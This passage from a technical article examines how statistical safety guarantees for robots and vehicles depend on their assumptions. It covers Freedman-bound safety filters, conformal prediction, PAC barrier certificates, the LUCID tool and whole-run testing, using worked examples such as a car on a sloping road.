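The guarantee comes from the Freedman bound in the first section, with a limit σ² on the conditional variance of h and a limit r on its one-step drop below the expected value. Write H = α^N·h(x₀) for the margin that remains if h shrinks as fast as the constraint allows for N steps. The probability of leaving the safe set within N steps is then at most

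exp(H/r) · (σ²N / (Hr + σ²N))^((Hr + σ²N)/r²)

The engineer chooses an acceptable risk, and the software solves for the α that achieves it. Only part of what enters this calculation has a proof behind it:

| Input | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exit-probability bound | Freedman's inequality | Proved |
| Correction for the curvature of h | Inequality for concave functions | Proved for a single obstacle |
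| Conditional mean and covariance of d | CVAE | Approximated |
| Variance limit σ² | Largest value in the recorded data | Measured |
| Largest drop r | Longest footstep | Measured |
| Positions of robot and obstacles | Onboard camera and laser scanner | Measured, treated as exact |

The bound is sensitive to errors in its approximated and measured inputs. If H is 0.5, r is 0.1 and σ is 0.02, the bound over 100 steps is 0.10. If σ is really 0.03, the bound rises to 0.31. An error in the conditional mean is worse because it accumulates. If it makes the filter overestimate the expected margin by 0.005, a quarter of the assumed σ, at every step, it can use up the whole margin of 0.5 in 100 steps.

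For longer runs, SHIELD recomputes α every N steps and adds up the risks of the blocks. In the paper's simulation, a block lasted 0.1 seconds and a run lasted 20 seconds, so a run had 200 blocks. The summed risk is informative only if the risk per block is below 0.5 per cent, because at that level the sum reaches 100 per cent.

The safety layer also puts the robot in conditions that differ from the CVAE's training data, which contain only obstacle-free walking. Near an obstacle, the filter makes the robot brake or step aside. The CVAE still receives the unfiltered command, because otherwise the residual and the filtered command would depend on each other. If a user steers the robot towards a person at 0.5 metres per second and the filter stops it, the CVAE's input combines a forward command with a stationary robot, which obstacle-free walking would hardly ever produce. If the robot walked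 ten per cent too slowly in training, the CVAE may predict the same shortfall of 0.05 metres per second here. The filter would then allow a forward command 0.05 metres per second higher than it should.

Two details of the implementation further weaken the link to the theorem. The filter runs at 100 Hz but the CVAE only at 0.83 Hz, so about 120 successive commands rely on the same prediction. The published algorithm also leaves the predicted mean out of the safety constraint, although the derivation includes it. This may be a misprint, but if the software also omits the mean, it drops the cross term again.

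In the hardware tests, the robot had to walk past fixed obstacles without touching them. Without a filter, it did not reliably avoid contact when following a planned path. A filter that ignored the residual either let the robot collide or made it take almost twice as long. With SHIELD, the robot passed single and multiple obstacles, and outdoors it avoided pedestrians. The paper does not report the number of trials, so these tests show that the learned correction is useful but can't confirm a probability. In simulation, the measured violation rate stayed well below the target, but the disturbances were zero-mean noise, so the simulation did not test how the method handles model error.

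### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a bound on the next residual without a model of its distribution. It works as follows:

1. Choose a score for each transition, such as the size of its residual, |e|.
2. Compute the scores of n recorded transitions that played no part in fitting the model.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. Predict that the next score will be at most q.

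The prediction is correct with probability at least 1 − ε if the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any position in the sorted list. With n = 99 and ε = 0.04, q is the 96th smallest score, and the new score is among the lowest 96 of 100 with probability 0.96.

This argument does not require the residual to be random. If the residual is a fixed function of the state, its scores are exchangeable whenever the states are. The argument also allows a constant bias, which just makes every score larger. Exchangeability therefore replaces the noise model's assumptions of zero mean and independence.

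The guarantee covers only one step and averages over states, so the bound may hold everywhere in the middle of the lane but fail everywhere at the edge. To cover 100 steps with probability 0.96 by adding up the per-step risks, the engineer needs ε = 0.0004 and therefore at least 2,499 recorded scores.

Wei, Gan and Burdick (2024), in *A Safety-Critical Framework for UGVs in Complex Environments*, use conformal prediction to bound the model error of a small ground vehicle. Their model ignores slipping, skidding, motor dynamics and communication delays. They drove the vehicle on rubber and foam floors, with and without its flippers, and computed the size of the model error at each recorded moment. They then computed the bound from a random subset of these values. They used it to strengthen the tracking controller and to set how far the planned path must stay from obstacles.

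Drawing a random subset makes the chosen scores exchangeable with others from the same recordings, but not with scores from the next drive. Wei and colleagues recorded the data with the original tracking controller, then used the resulting bound to change that controller. The new controller may lead to different speeds, turns and amounts of slip.

### A new controller and new residuals

In a small example of how badly this can go, the noise-free residual is again e = 0.04x, now caused by the slope of the road. An engineer records the car under a cautious controller that removes a fifth of the deviation at every step. The recorded positions are spread evenly up to 20 centimetres on either side of the middle. For ε = 0.04, conformal prediction gives a bound of about 7.7 millimetres, which is correct for the cautious controller.

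The engineer then switches to the usual gentle controller, for which the model predicts x⁺ = 0.99x. The actual loop is again the unstable x⁺ = 1.03x, and a car that starts 10 centimetres from the middle, well within the recorded range, leaves the lane at step 78. Under the 7.7-millimetre bound it should have stayed in, because the previous section showed that a noise-free car never leaves its lane if the model error stays below one centimetre. But only the first 23 of the car's 78 residuals are within the bound. The road and the residual at each position are unchanged, but the gentle controller lets the car reach positions that the cautious one avoided.

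If the distribution of the residual at each state stays the same under the new conditions, the engineer can reweight the scores. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019 to weight each recorded score by how much more often its state occurs under the new conditions than under the old ones. The engineer has to know these ratios, and no weights can make up for states missing from the record, such as positions more than 20 centimetres from the middle. Hidden states can also violate the condition that the distribution at each state stays the same, as explained in the section on the certified probability.

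Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, instead give recent scores more weight. The score from j steps ago gets weight ρʲ, where ρ is slightly below 1. They argue that exchangeability is too strong an assumption for flight data, which are correlated in time and come from changing conditions. A neural network learns the residual during the flight, and conformal prediction bounds the network's remaining error. In their experiment, a 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second.

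Pan and colleagues assume that the dynamics and the trajectory are smooth, with known limits on how fast they can change. They also state that the weighted bound holds with the full probability 1 − ε, but in 2023 Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved only that, with such weights, the probability falls short of 1 − ε by at most a weighted sum of terms that measure how far the data are from exchangeable. Weighting recent data more heavily makes this sum smaller, because recent data usually resemble the next step more closely, but the sum is zero only if the changes leave the data exchangeable.

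Forgetting old data also limits the confidence level of a finite bound. The method gives at least 1 − ρ of the total weight to an infinite score, however long the record is, so a finite bound requires ε ≥ 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9, the engineer can't get a finite bound that holds with probability above 0.9.

For the car on the sloping road, weighting alone would fail because each residual is larger than all the earlier ones from that run. Relearning the model would help much more, since if the engineer knows that the error is proportional to x, a single noise-free transition determines the factor 0.04.

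### A guarantee from sampled disturbances

Other methods are designed to certify a whole run without knowing the distribution of the disturbances. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) assumes a plant x⁺ = f(x, d) with known f and an i.i.d. disturbance d. Like Lavaei's certificate, its "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee combines a safety probability with a confidence in the data.

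Their method takes M sampled disturbances and looks for a function h that is at most zero outside the safe set and satisfies

h(f(x, d)) ≥ γh(x)

for every safe state x and every sampled d, where γ is between 0 and 1. The certified region is the set of safe states where h is positive. If h is linear in its m coefficients and

M ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + m)

then, with confidence 1 − δ, the plant stays in the region for N steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^N from every state in it. The method gives no guarantee if the region is empty. To certify 0.96 for 100 steps with 95 per cent confidence and a quadratic h, which has three coefficients, the engineer needs about 29,400 samples.

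The exponent N comes from assuming that the disturbances are independent, so that whatever has happened so far, the next one keeps the plant in the region with probability at least 1 − ε. An unknown residual that depends on the state violates this assumption. On the sloping road, every residual recorded under the cautious controller is at most eight millimetres, so h = 1 − x² satisfies the inequality for all of them, however many samples the engineer takes. The method can therefore certify the whole lane for the gentle controller, even though the car leaves the lane at step 78.

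A residual that is constant within each run is less of a problem. The inequality has to hold at every safe state for each sampled d, so a sampled disturbance can repeat forever without taking the plant out of the region. In the record with two crosswinds, the samples are +2 and −2 centimetres. Either wind, if it persists, eventually pushes the car out of any region inside the lane, so the method correctly fails to certify the car. If the engineer takes one sample from each of M independent runs, the same reasoning shows that a new run with a constant disturbance stays in the region with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever its length.

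Wu and colleagues also offer a version that requires a barrier inequality to hold only on average over the samples. It is less conservative, but for general nonlinear plants its guarantee covers only one step, because it holds for one fixed state at a time and a run passes through many states that nobody can choose in advance. Extending the guarantee to 100 steps by assuming independence would again give the false 0.96 for the two crosswinds.

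Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2024) make a similar assumption in an earlier paper, *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems*. They model the plant as x⁺ = f(x) + η, where f is known and η is drawn independently at every step. They note that sampling the noise is equivalent to measuring the full state, since η = x⁺ − f(x). In practice, the "noise samples" are therefore residuals, and they are samples of noise only if f is exact, which an engineer with an imperfect model cannot assume.

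### LUCID

*LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does not require f to be known. Its data are transitions, pairs of a state and the state that followed. To check condition 4, the tool estimates the expected value of B after a step from x as a weighted sum of B over the recorded next states, with weights that depend on how close each recorded starting state is to x. It then searches for a barrier made of sines and cosines and reports the usual certified probability, 1 − (η + βN).

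The starting states must be drawn independently and uniformly from the state space, and the noise must be i.i.d., but the residual of a simpler model need not be i.i.d. The tool learns the next state as a function of the present one, so a fixed, state-dependent model error is part of what it learns, and there may be no noise at all. Uniform sampling would also have revealed the slope of the road at the edge of the lane.

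This works only if the engineer can measure the full state and start the plant in any state, including close to danger. Both are easy in a simulator. Placing a real quadrotor at a chosen position and speed doesn't set the motion of the surrounding air, so the average over the recorded transitions may be wrong for a flight.

Finite data also leave an estimation error. The tool can tighten condition 4 by a margin called the robustness radius, and the certificate is statistically valid only if this radius is large enough. The user sets the radius, which raises the same difficulty as the Lipschitz constants in the previous section. Two of the benchmarks used 1,000 transitions each, and their certificates apply only to the distribution estimated from the data. They gave probabilities of 0.63 and 0.52 for five steps. For a simulated car controlled by a neural network as it overtakes another car,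 the probability was 0.54, and the calculation took over an hour and a half.

### Whole runs and single steps

Casablanca and colleagues compared these figures with direct simulation of complete runs from selected starting states, which gave safety probabilities of about 0.95 to 1. They rightly point out that such estimates apply only to the chosen starting states, while a barrier covers a whole set. But with complete runs, the engineer does not have to assume anything about how the steps within a run depend on one another, an advantage that matters more when the residual is in doubt.

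An engineer can run the real plant with the final controller and record only whether each run was safe. If the runs are i.i.d., a bound on the probability of a safe run holds even when the residual within a run is biased, depends on the state or comes from hidden dynamics. After 74 runs without a failure, the engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that this probability is at least 0.96. The calculation is the same as for the simulated runs in the section on redrawn model error, but the result does not depend on a posterior because the runs come from the plant itself.

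Conformal prediction also applies to whole runs, which can be scored by their largest deviation from the middle of the lane. If 24 recorded runs and the next one are exchangeable, the next run's largest deviation is at most the largest of the 24 with probability at least 24/25, or 0.96. This guarantee takes fewer runs than one with a separate confidence level because the 0.96 is an average over possible sets of recorded runs.

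The two crosswinds show the difference between sampling whole runs and sampling single steps. When single-step residuals are shuffled and drawn independently, the car appears safe, but in the complete runs every car leaves its lane. Both collections contain the same residuals, but shuffling removes the information about which ones came from the same run.

Making the runs independent still takes care. Conditions must vary between runs as they will in use, and no run may affect the next. If the probability is for a fleet, each run must use a randomly chosen vehicle. A new controller requires new runs.

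Complete runs also take longer to collect than single transitions. A hundred-step run provides a hundred transitions for a single-step method but only one safe or unsafe outcome. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a plant fails in at most one run in a million, an engineer would need about three million runs without a failure.
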